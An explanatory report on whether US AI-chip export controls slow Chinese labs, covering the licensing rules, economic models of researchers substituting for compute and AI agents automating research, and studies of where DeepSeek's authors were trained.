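# Chinese AI Labs' Home-Trained Researchers and the Effectiveness of US Chip Export Controls

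## What the chip controls restrict and what counts as home-trained talent

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to supply China with the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). The rules also cover much of the machinery that makes such chips and, since November 2026, large-scale renting of chips in other countries. US officials want to sustain the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's development of competitive capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Chinese companies have still continued to release strong AI models. They draw on a large research workforce that studied mostly in China and that the chip rules do not cover. The controls' success depends partly on how well these researchers can make up for the chips they lack.

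### What AI chips do in a lab

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications at once. A modern AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and building and running the model consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. One chip is far too slow for this, so companies link thousands of them, and performance then depends on how fast the chips exchange data as well as how fast each one is. Compute is the amount of calculation available to a lab, which depends on how many chips it has, how fast they are and how long they run.

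Labs use compute for experiments, training and inference. Researchers run experiments to find out which ideas work, and a final training run then produces the model that the company releases. Inference is running the released model to answer users, and every answer uses compute.

The final training run takes a small share of an AI company's research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed their shares, the estimates were 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. These estimates are highly uncertain (excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its figure to about 12%), but at all three companies most of the money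 went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that serving users took about half of OpenAI's total compute in 2025.

A lab short of chips can therefore run fewer experiments, which are the main thing its researchers need chips for. A company that follows the leaders has an offsetting advantage, since it can learn from them which ideas work and skip some of the searching. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that explanation but Z.ai's does not, so Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion.

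### The thresholds and the chips built to fit them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export licensing at the Commerce Department, issued the first rule in October 2022. It restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading AI chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. To get below the limit, it cut the speed of the link between chips to 400 gigabytes a second, but it kept the H800's peak calculating speed equal to the H100's. Chinese firms could legally buy the H800 until November 2023, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek used it for the models that made it famous in January 2025.

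BIS closed that gap in October 2023 with a new measure, total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H800 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, against a limit of 4,800. A second test, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area, so that a chip cannot escape the controls just by being small.

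Nvidia's next design for China was the H20, which had much less computing power but fast memory, making it better suited to running models for users than to training them. It earned the company $12–15 billion in 2024, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell it to China, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. The administration reversed itself in July, and in August it approved sales on condition that the US government received 15% of the proceeds. By then Chinese authorities were telling companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it.

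The H200 matches the H100's peak speed and has more memory. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow its sale to China. A rule effective on 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* gives the ceilings as a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters must certify that US supply is sufficient, have the chips tested in the United States, and screen customers and remote users. The president also added a 25% tariff.

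Few of these chips have reached China. Licensing records that a House committee released in November 2026 cover more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, all marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries that Beijing had approved in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, has to stay outside the mainland. Beijing's own reluctance therefore explains part of the 2026 shortage. Brookings attributes that reluctance to a wish to build up Chinese chipmakers and to the experience with the H20, which showed that Washington may withdraw permission it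 has just given.

### Chipmaking tools, US persons and rented chips

The October 2022 rule also covered the equipment for producing advanced chips, because banning chips alone would achieve little for long if China could make equally good ones. BIS added more equipment in 2023, and the US government negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms make much of this equipment, to align their controls with its own. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on, to the controls. It also put 140 more Chinese and China-linked companies on the Entity List, its list of organisations that need a licence for controlled goods. But Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make such memory, was still not on the Entity List in September 2025 and could buy American tools. A bill introduced in April 2026 would tighten the equipment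 rules and press allies to match them.

One clause requires "US persons", meaning American companies, citizens and permanent residents, to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. BIS narrowed the wording in October 2023 to avoid unintended effects, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The clause can keep an American engineer out of a Chinese chip factory, but it does not apply to a Chinese citizen who designs AI models in Hangzhou.

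Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could lawfully rent one abroad. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations do not cover providing computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted such renting as part of a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it.

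The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 ended the arrangement for large users. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one, and a change of use after delivery counts as a transfer. At 15,800 TPP a chip, the threshold is about 760 H100s, whereas OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of some 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for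 American-owned buyers, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

Four days later BIS filed another rule adding the Singapore-based computing company Megaspeed and six other firms in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms would divert chips but did not assert that they had done so.

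| What a Chinese lab might seek | US position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips above the January 2026 ceilings, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| The H200 and weaker data-centre chips | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
| High-bandwidth memory | Licence needed for all of China |
| Advanced chipmaking tools | Licence depends on the tool, the buyer and the use |
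| Rented chips abroad, above about 760 H100s | Chip supplier needs a licence; existing services have until February 2027 |
| Rented chips abroad, below that level | The November rule does not apply |
| Researchers educated in China | No chip rule applies |

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting the controls to slow Chinese AI without halting it runs as follows.

1. AI progress depends on compute and on researchers.
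2. The controls cut China's compute and leave its supply of researchers alone.
3. China trains its own researchers.
4. Researchers can partly make up for missing compute, by finding methods that get more capability out of each chip.

Conclusion: the controls slow Chinese AI progress but do not stop it.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second is true of the legal texts, but in practice smuggling, rented chips and Chinese-made chips have all reduced the size of the cut, and Beijing's import restrictions have added to it.

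The argument depends mostly on the word "partly" in the fourth premise. If good researchers could replace chips entirely, the controls would not slow Chinese labs, and if they could not replace chips at all, a larger or better staff would not help a lab that had run short of them. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) also objects that a more efficient method makes every chip more valuable, and American labs can apply the same method to many more chips. Chinese research could therefore improve Chinese models without bringing them closer to American ones.

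Even if all four premises are true, they do not show that the policy failed, because the stated purpose of the controls was to slow China. How much the controls slow it remains an open question, and there are at least three ways to measure this. The most familiar is the capability lag, the time between a US model reaching some level of performance and a Chinese model matching it. Another is cost, since a lab with older or weaker chips may reach the same level on the same date but pay more for hardware, electricity and engineering time. The last is capacity to serve users, because a lab with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between research and customers. A lab can hold one of these steady by letting another worsen, so a short capability lag does not prove that the controls have had no effect.

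Any such measurement should compare China with how it would have done with free access to chips, which nobody can observe. The result also depends on when the measurement is made. The Foundation for American Innovation noted in January 2025 that new chip generations take two to three years to develop and ship, so the controls, complete only since October 2023, had not yet had time to have much effect.

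### Three meanings of "domestic talent"

The third premise needs a definition of "home-trained", because counts of Chinese talent differ in whom they include. Some count all Chinese-origin researchers, meaning everyone whose first degree is from a university in China, wherever they work now. Others count everyone who currently works in China, including returnees, who studied or worked abroad and came back. The strictest count only home-trained researchers, whose entire recorded education and career have been in China.

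Suppose three students graduate from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The first earns a doctorate at Stanford and joins OpenAI. She is Chinese-origin but does not work for a Chinese lab. The second also earns a doctorate at Stanford, then returns to China to join ByteDance. He is part of China's current workforce, but an American university trained him. Only the third, who stays in Beijing for her doctorate and joins DeepSeek, is home-trained.

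The definition of "home-trained" can change the count considerably. In Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found that nearly all of DeepSeek's researchers had been educated or trained in China, but only "more than half" had never left. The right group for judging what Chinese labs can do today is the people working in China, including returnees. The home-trained group matters most for judging what China could do if American universities admitted none of its students, because these researchers never depended on a US visa. Studies often reconstruct careers from the affiliations printed on scientific papers, so they can miss a year abroad that produced no paper and overstate the home-trained share.

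### Who holds which view

Among those who think the controls fail, Brookings argues that they have shut American firms out of the Chinese market and pushed China to build its own chips. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, has long made a similar argument about Chinese self-reliance. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls on hardware alone "will largely fail", because smuggling is widespread, better algorithms save compute, and putting AI to use across an economy matters more than having the best model. Among supporters, the Foundation for American Innovation holds that the controls constrain China's total compute, whatever a single lab achieves. Chris McGuire, in *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to Congress in November 2025, ranked them among the most powerful tools the United States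 has. Anthropic wants tighter controls; according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, it reasons that AI may soon speed up its own development and that the American lead in compute counts most before then. Zegart and Johnston argue that export controls and spending on compute are not enough by themselves, and that the United States must also compete to attract and keep researchers. The first two camps differ less on the facts than in their conclusions. Brookings accepts that the controls have left Chinese models months behind the American frontier, but doubts that a gap of a few months justifies the harm.

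## Economic models of whether researchers can replace chips

Economists can put a number on the "partly" in the fourth premise. They start from a production function, an equation that gives output for any combination of inputs. For a lab whose inputs are compute and researchers, a standard choice is a function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Y is research output, the pace at which the lab finds better methods. K is its research compute and L is its research labour. Both are multiples of a starting level, so K = 0.1 means a tenth of the original compute. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute at that starting level. The exponent r determines how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − r).

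If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab that has lost most of its compute can still reach any level of output by hiring enough people. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input puts a ceiling on output. If it is exactly 1, where r is 0, the equation becomes Y = K^a × L^(1 − a), and output still has no ceiling, but the lab has to hire many more people than it would with an elasticity above 1.

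### A lab that loses nine-tenths of its compute

The table shows a lab's output after its compute is cut to a tenth, as a share of its original output. The lab starts with K, L and Y all equal to 1, and the weight a is 0.5.

| Elasticity | Same staff | Twice the staff | Ten times the staff | Staff needed to restore output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 75% | 302% | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 32% | 45% | 100% | 10 times |
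| 0.5 | 18% | 19% | 20% | No number is enough |

At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, and the lab restores its output when 0.5√0.1 + 0.5√L = 1. That gives √L = 1.68 and L = 2.8. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the equation becomes Y = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). With K at 0.1, the first term in the denominator is already 5, so Y stays below one-fifth however large L becomes.

The size of the cut in compute also matters. At the same elasticity of 0.5, a lab that loses a fifth of its compute can restore its output with a third more researchers, but no number of researchers is enough for a lab that loses half. Smuggled and rented chips may therefore help a Chinese lab out of proportion to their number, if they leave it with enough compute for hiring to make up the rest of the loss.

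The weight of 0.5 is only a convenient assumption. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a lab that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to its importance, so compute's weight, *a*, should equal its share of the research budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would make *a* closer to two-thirds. With that weight, the same tenfold cut in compute requires 5.6 times as many researchers at an elasticity of 2, and 100 times as many at an elasticity of 1.

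### Estimates from the spending of four labs

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate the elasticity for leading AI labs. Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves without more chips, but the elasticity also matters for a lab under export controls.

They inferred it from how labs spent their money. Over the past decade compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two are close substitutes, labs should have responded by buying far more compute per employee, and if they are strong complements the ratio should hardly have moved. In symbols,

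ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where σ is the elasticity, w the average wage and p the price of compute. When wages double relative to the price of compute, an elasticity of 2.58 implies about six times as much compute per researcher, and an elasticity of zero implies no change.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, and training compute and chip rental prices come from the research group Epoch AI. Wages come from company accounts where these exist and otherwise from job postings, news reports and salary websites.

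With raw compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make researchers a good replacement for chips. Their other version counts experiments. As the leading models grow, experiments have to grow with them to remain informative, so this version replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

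The factor x reflects how well researchers extrapolate from small experiments. If a run at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, x is 1,000. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative elasticities, but the margin of error easily includes zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions disagree because they measure different prices. Compute became cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of one frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same years, wages shrank as a share of the labs' spending. If the relevant price is that of compute, labs were switching to an input that had become cheaper, as they would if compute and researchers were substitutes. If it is the price of an experiment, labs were spending more on an input that had become more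 expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

The split held in all but one of the further checks. The estimates were 2.30 and −0.01 for DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, and 1.49 and −0.77 for the years from 2020 alone. A different way of calculating compute prices lowered the first estimate to 0.89, just on the complements side of the line.

There are good reasons to distrust both numbers. Whitfill and Wu's only source for research compute was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio was constant, but nobody knows whether it was. In the experiments version, the fixed ratio also means that the number of experiments per lab never changes and the same training-compute figure appears on both sides of the regression, so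 the close fit is not very reassuring.

The pay data are another weak point. For many company-years, Whitfill and Wu had only salaries and assumed these were 40% of total pay. Much of the rest is equity, and its share is unlikely to have stayed constant while the value of these companies rose so much.

The method also assumes that each lab had the cheapest mix of staff and compute every year. Headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic doubled or tripled annually between 2022 and 2024, and a company growing that fast may not yet have recruited nearly as many people as it wants. Bulk discounts on chips and long waits for delivery also undermine this assumption. DeepSeek, the only Chinese lab in the data, is covered only for 2023 and 2024, when export controls were already in force and the rental price of chips was a poor indicator of how many it could get.

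Whitfill and Wu note that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the answer, but it did. This somewhat favours the experiments version, although its data are worse. A year later, both helped write the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive. It proposes that labs give teams random amounts of staff and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

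If the experiments version is closer to the truth, a lab with few chips can still train smaller models. Each near-frontier experiment then needs less compute, which keeps E where it was, but the lab's models will be weaker than its rivals'. Its researchers can also raise x by learning to predict more from small runs. Neither version of the model accounts for this skill, because both treat all employees as identical. The number of researchers China trains is therefore only part of what one would need to know to judge whether they can replace chips.

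### When an innovation narrows the gap

The production function covers only the search for better methods. To match a rival's model, a lab also has to train one, and that model's capability depends on both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability the lab gets from a given amount of compute. A lab with a tenth of its rival's training compute needs methods ten times as efficient. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect include a threefold efficiency gain per year for the first and largest stage of training and a tenfold gain per year for the whole development process. At those rates, a tenfold shortfall equals one to two years of progress, which the lab has to make up on top of whatever its rivals achieve in the meantime.

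Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that an innovation narrows the gap between labs only if it helps those with little compute much more than those with a lot. If both become five times as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. The main innovations in DeepSeek's V3 model do not clearly meet this condition, since Epoch AI expected in early 2025 that they would also improve models trained at the largest scales.

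A compute-poor lab could meet the condition by out-inventing its rivals. Scarcity may help, since it pushes researchers to find methods that save compute, and a lab with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. But testing ideas takes compute, and richer labs can also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI therefore expects compute-rich labs to innovate faster.

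Copying an advance takes fewer resources than discovering it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. Yet even a lab that understood everything about a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. American labs can also easily learn from Chinese labs that publish their methods and release their models' weights, which weakens the one-sided advantage that a lab with little compute needs.

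The most promising route is distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A much smaller model with 32 billion weights, trained on R1's outputs, scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Distillation cut the compute needed by several orders of magnitude on a different mathematics test, but only several-fold on a test of graduate-level science. Savings across a broad range of abilities are probably closer to several-fold. The fully open model Olmo 3 needed a sixth as much training text as comparable models, partly because of distillation.

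Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. MiniMax may have obtained up to 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. But the leading labs can withhold their best models, and distillation does not replace the large-scale trial and error through which models learn to reason in varied settings. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it, and concludes that labs with less compute probably cannot make up the whole disadvantage. Epoch describes its evidence as limited and does not rule out a breakthrough that would change this conclusion.

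### Finding better methods and profiting from them

Epoch AI's doubts about the first route depend partly on how much compute it takes to discover something useful. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that went into training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it uses the paper that introduced the innovation to calculate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

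Many of the 36 innovations took little compute to develop. Eight chips of a 2016 type were enough to develop the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no calculation because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical work, although testing them could require many chips at once. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if every researcher had been limited to eight H100s, or to the total compute that trained OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, whose existing hardware is probably sufficient.

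That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Papers report the experiments that worked and leave out the failures and much of the later testing at scale. The sample excludes whatever OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have kept secret, as well as the reinforcement learning that became central to reasoning models. Each innovation also counts equally, so half of the list could account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

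Computing requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware capacity needed across the whole list roughly doubled each year. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. That is slightly more than the roughly 760 that one foreign data centre may provide to Chinese companies before the November 2026 rule applies, but far fewer than a large Chinese company owns.

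Other researchers have studied how much a better method helps labs of different sizes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements cut compute by less than half, and together those they tested made training less than ten times more efficient at small scale.

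They then trained models of increasing size with the Transformer and with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets puts the early Transformer's advantage at about 350-fold. Labs also learned around 2022 to balance the size of a model against the amount of text it is trained on, and this gain also depended on scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the roughly 3,400-fold progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. For someone training at a millionth of 2023 budgets, progress over the same period could have been as little as 20-fold.

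A method can take little compute to discover and still benefit mainly those with many chips, as the Transformer did. Barnett's result makes it plausible that Chinese researchers will continue to find good methods, but Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to expect those methods to be worth more to American labs. They add that an important idea may look unimpressive in small experiments, so a lab without much compute could discard it.

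However, the study's largest test model had only 29 million weights, so the 350-fold figure is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude. The leading Chinese labs also train at large enough scales to get most of the benefit from a design like the Transformer. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out improvements in reasoning and training data.

### When the researchers run on chips

In all of these models so far, people do the research. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, now do part of it. Whitfill and Wu provide for this with an equation for research labour:

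L = H + AK_inf/c

H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute available for running models, A is algorithmic efficiency, and c is the compute needed to run one agent that can do a researcher's job. Because these agents run on compute, a lab that loses compute loses labour as well as experiments.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of research output for every day of human work. Based on that ratio, the next scenario assumes that agents supply three-quarters of a lab's labour, and repeats the tenfold cut in compute with the same human staff.

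| Elasticity | Output, humans only | Output, agents do three-quarters | Output, fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 15% | 10% |

At an elasticity of 2, the lab with agents needs 11 times as many human researchers to restore its output, compared with 2.8 times for the lab without agents. With full automation, the elasticity no longer matters, because both inputs fall to a tenth and output falls with them. Better methods (a higher A) reduce the loss by letting the lab run more agents on each chip, but its rivals can use better methods too.

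The cost of AI agents is already comparable to that of staff. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, while a junior scientist there earns about $350,000. Running the models costs OpenAI less than the list price, however. The heaviest users used up to $23,000 worth a day. A Chinese lab short of chips would struggle to give its researchers as much AI, however good they are.

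How far agents replace researchers is less clear. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for serving models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work. The equation above, which treats one agent as equal to one researcher at everything, does not yet describe any lab.

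*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a more realistic model. Research consists of many complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do, though their share shrinks as AI improves. As long as any of these tasks remain, they limit the pace of research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of "taste", the judgement about which ideas deserve an experiment. In that case, agents make people with good judgement more valuable, and China's large supply of researchers remains a major advantage. That advantage would disappear only when agents can do the last human tasks as well.

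Nobody knows how close AI research is to full automation. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress would start to accelerate, even with no growth in staff or chips, if each one-point gain on an index of AI capability made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% and rising. Rhodium Group describes full automation as "not yet possible but may be nearing", and sees it as the main point of dispute behind current chip policy. Anthropic and others who want tighter controls expect it to give the leader a decisive advantage, while Jensen Huang and his allies regard it as one more step in the normal development of AI.

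Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that agents' contribution to research was perhaps noticeable but would probably become much larger within a few years. Agents could then widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same, because labs with more chips would be able to run more agents as researchers. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, before most students entering Chinese universities this year finish their first degree.

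## Studies of the authors behind DeepSeek's models

The third premise of the argument, that China trains its own researchers, concerns who they are and where they studied, while the economic models include only how many there are. Much of the evidence for this premise comes from DeepSeek, whose papers name the people who worked on each model, so outsiders can look up their careers. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston have done this twice. They found that more than half of these people never left China, but this result depends heavily on how they looked up the careers.

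### What the two studies counted

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, began with the 223 people named on the five papers that DeepSeek published from January 2024 to January 2025. They looked up each person in OpenAlex, a free database that sorts scientific papers into author profiles. A profile contains the institutions printed beside the author's name on each paper, and they used a script to turn these into a career history. An author whose papers list Peking University in 2019, Stanford in 2021 and Peking University again in 2022 would count as having gone to the United States and returned.

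Zegart and Johnston found profiles for 211 of the 223 people and institutions for 201. Of the people with known institutions, 111 had only Chinese ones on record, which makes them home-trained. Forty-nine had a US affiliation at some point. The affiliation lasted one year for 31 of them, two to four years for nine, and five years or more for the other nine.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same two authors. It adds the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models and applies a stricter rule about whom to include.

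| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Home-trained | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Thirteen had spent five or more years in the United States, and most of them also returned to China. The length of a stay did not predict whether someone returned. Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States has two problems: it trains researchers who then leave, and China now produces others who never come.

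The share of authors without usable data rose from a tenth to almost a quarter. In 2025, the ten people who had a profile but no institution averaged 4.4 publications, and Zegart and Johnston took them to be junior staff. Junior staff at a company in Hangzhou are probably recent graduates of Chinese universities, so leaving them out may lower the home-trained share. In 2026, the share could be anywhere from 41% to 65%, depending on how many of the 85 missing authors were home-trained.

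### Annotators, core authors and citations

Many of the authors are not researchers. The V3 paper lists 148 people under research and engineering, 30 under data annotation, 17 under business and compliance, and two under more than one heading. Data annotators label or write the examples a model learns from. A Chinese company would hire annotators and compliance staff locally however good or bad the country's AI departments were, so their education provides little evidence about the supply of scientists. If all 47 people in the two non-research groups were in the 2025 sample and were home-trained, the home-trained share of the remaining authors would be 64 of 154, or 42%.

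DeepSeek's longest-serving authors also seem less likely to be home-trained than the rest. Zegart and Johnston call the 31 people who appear on every paper the "Key Team". In 2025 they had data on the institutions of 28 of them, half of whom had spent time abroad. In the update, 31 people again appear on every paper, and only ten of them are home-trained. Appearing on every paper partly reflects length of service, and one member of the team also worked as an annotator, but the group includes DeepSeek's founder and several lead authors on its R1 reasoning model.

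The authors with US affiliations are the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations in the update. In 2025 their average was about twice that of the whole pool, and Zegart and Johnston described them as "central contributors". If that description is right, the headline figure understates how much DeepSeek has benefited from American training.

However, citation counts are a poor guide to this. Every author of a paper gets credit for all its citations, so an annotator named on the R1 paper could become highly cited within a year. According to the update, part of the rise in the median came from the attention that DeepSeek's work received in 2025.

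Anyone on all seven papers must also be on the first five, so the 31 people in the core group in 2026 should be the same as those in 2025, unless the update recounted the older papers. But 14 of them were counted as home-trained in 2025 and only ten in 2026, so at least four lost that status in a year when they were helping to write DeepSeek's papers. They may have moved abroad, but OpenAlex more likely changed their profiles.

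### Evidence that the database merged namesakes

A table in the 2025 report lists the 65 US institutions with which the 49 authors had been affiliated. Some are unsurprising, such as Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Google. At least a dozen are hospitals, medical schools, or drug and clinical research companies, including Pfizer, Amgen, Otsuka and Boston Children's Hospital. According to the table, DeepSeek authors were still affiliated with Otsuka and Boston Children's Hospital in 2025.

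Zegart treated this variety as a real finding. In a podcast recorded in July (Hoover Institution, 2025), she said that some of the authors had been in medical or bioengineering programmes and called the pattern "unusual". Her interviewer, Elizabeth Economy, linked it to the founder's stated wish to hire people from different fields. Some cases may reflect such hiring, or computer scientists writing papers with doctors. For many of the others, a simpler explanation is that the profile contains papers by a different person with the same name.

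The career of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supports this explanation. Zegart and Johnston list him among those who moved repeatedly between China and the United States. *DeepSeek and AI Innovation* (Allen, 2025), however, reports that he took his bachelor's and master's degrees at Zhejiang University and then ran a Chinese hedge fund. *Forget the Leaderboard* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) describes him as a rare founder of a leading Chinese lab with no known period in the United States or at a Western lab.

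The 2025 study lists Zhenda Xie, a member of the core group, as having spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, an American optics society. Allen looked him up by hand and found that he had studied only in China and had interned at Microsoft's research lab in Asia. The database places Dejian Yang, a core contributor to R1, at the drug-research company Pharmaron in Britain and then at a university in Sydney. It also lists Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang as having stayed in the United States after training there, although both worked on all five of DeepSeek's papers.

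Three entries in the table probably come from another kind of error. ORCID issues identification numbers to researchers, Creative Commons publishes copyright licences, and Optica publishes journals, so their names often appear on the first page of a paper even when none of its authors work for them. OpenAlex extracts institutions automatically from affiliation text and may have recorded these names as affiliations by mistake.

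### Why Chinese names are hard to separate

She, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I*, explain why the problem is worse for Chinese names. The hundred most common surnames cover about 87% of the population, and few people have a middle name or initial to tell them apart. International databases also write names in pinyin, the spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, which makes many different names look the same. For example, "Wang Wei" can stand for at least three combinations of characters.

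They measured the effect using 65,241 papers from Chinese physics journals. The papers contained 81,177 different author names in Chinese characters but only 68,601 in pinyin. They then ran a program that separates namesakes by comparing their co-authors, institutions, subjects and citations. It identified 106,411 people from the Chinese version and 99,222 from the pinyin version, or 7% fewer. OpenAlex has to separate namesakes across every discipline and country, not just in Chinese physics.

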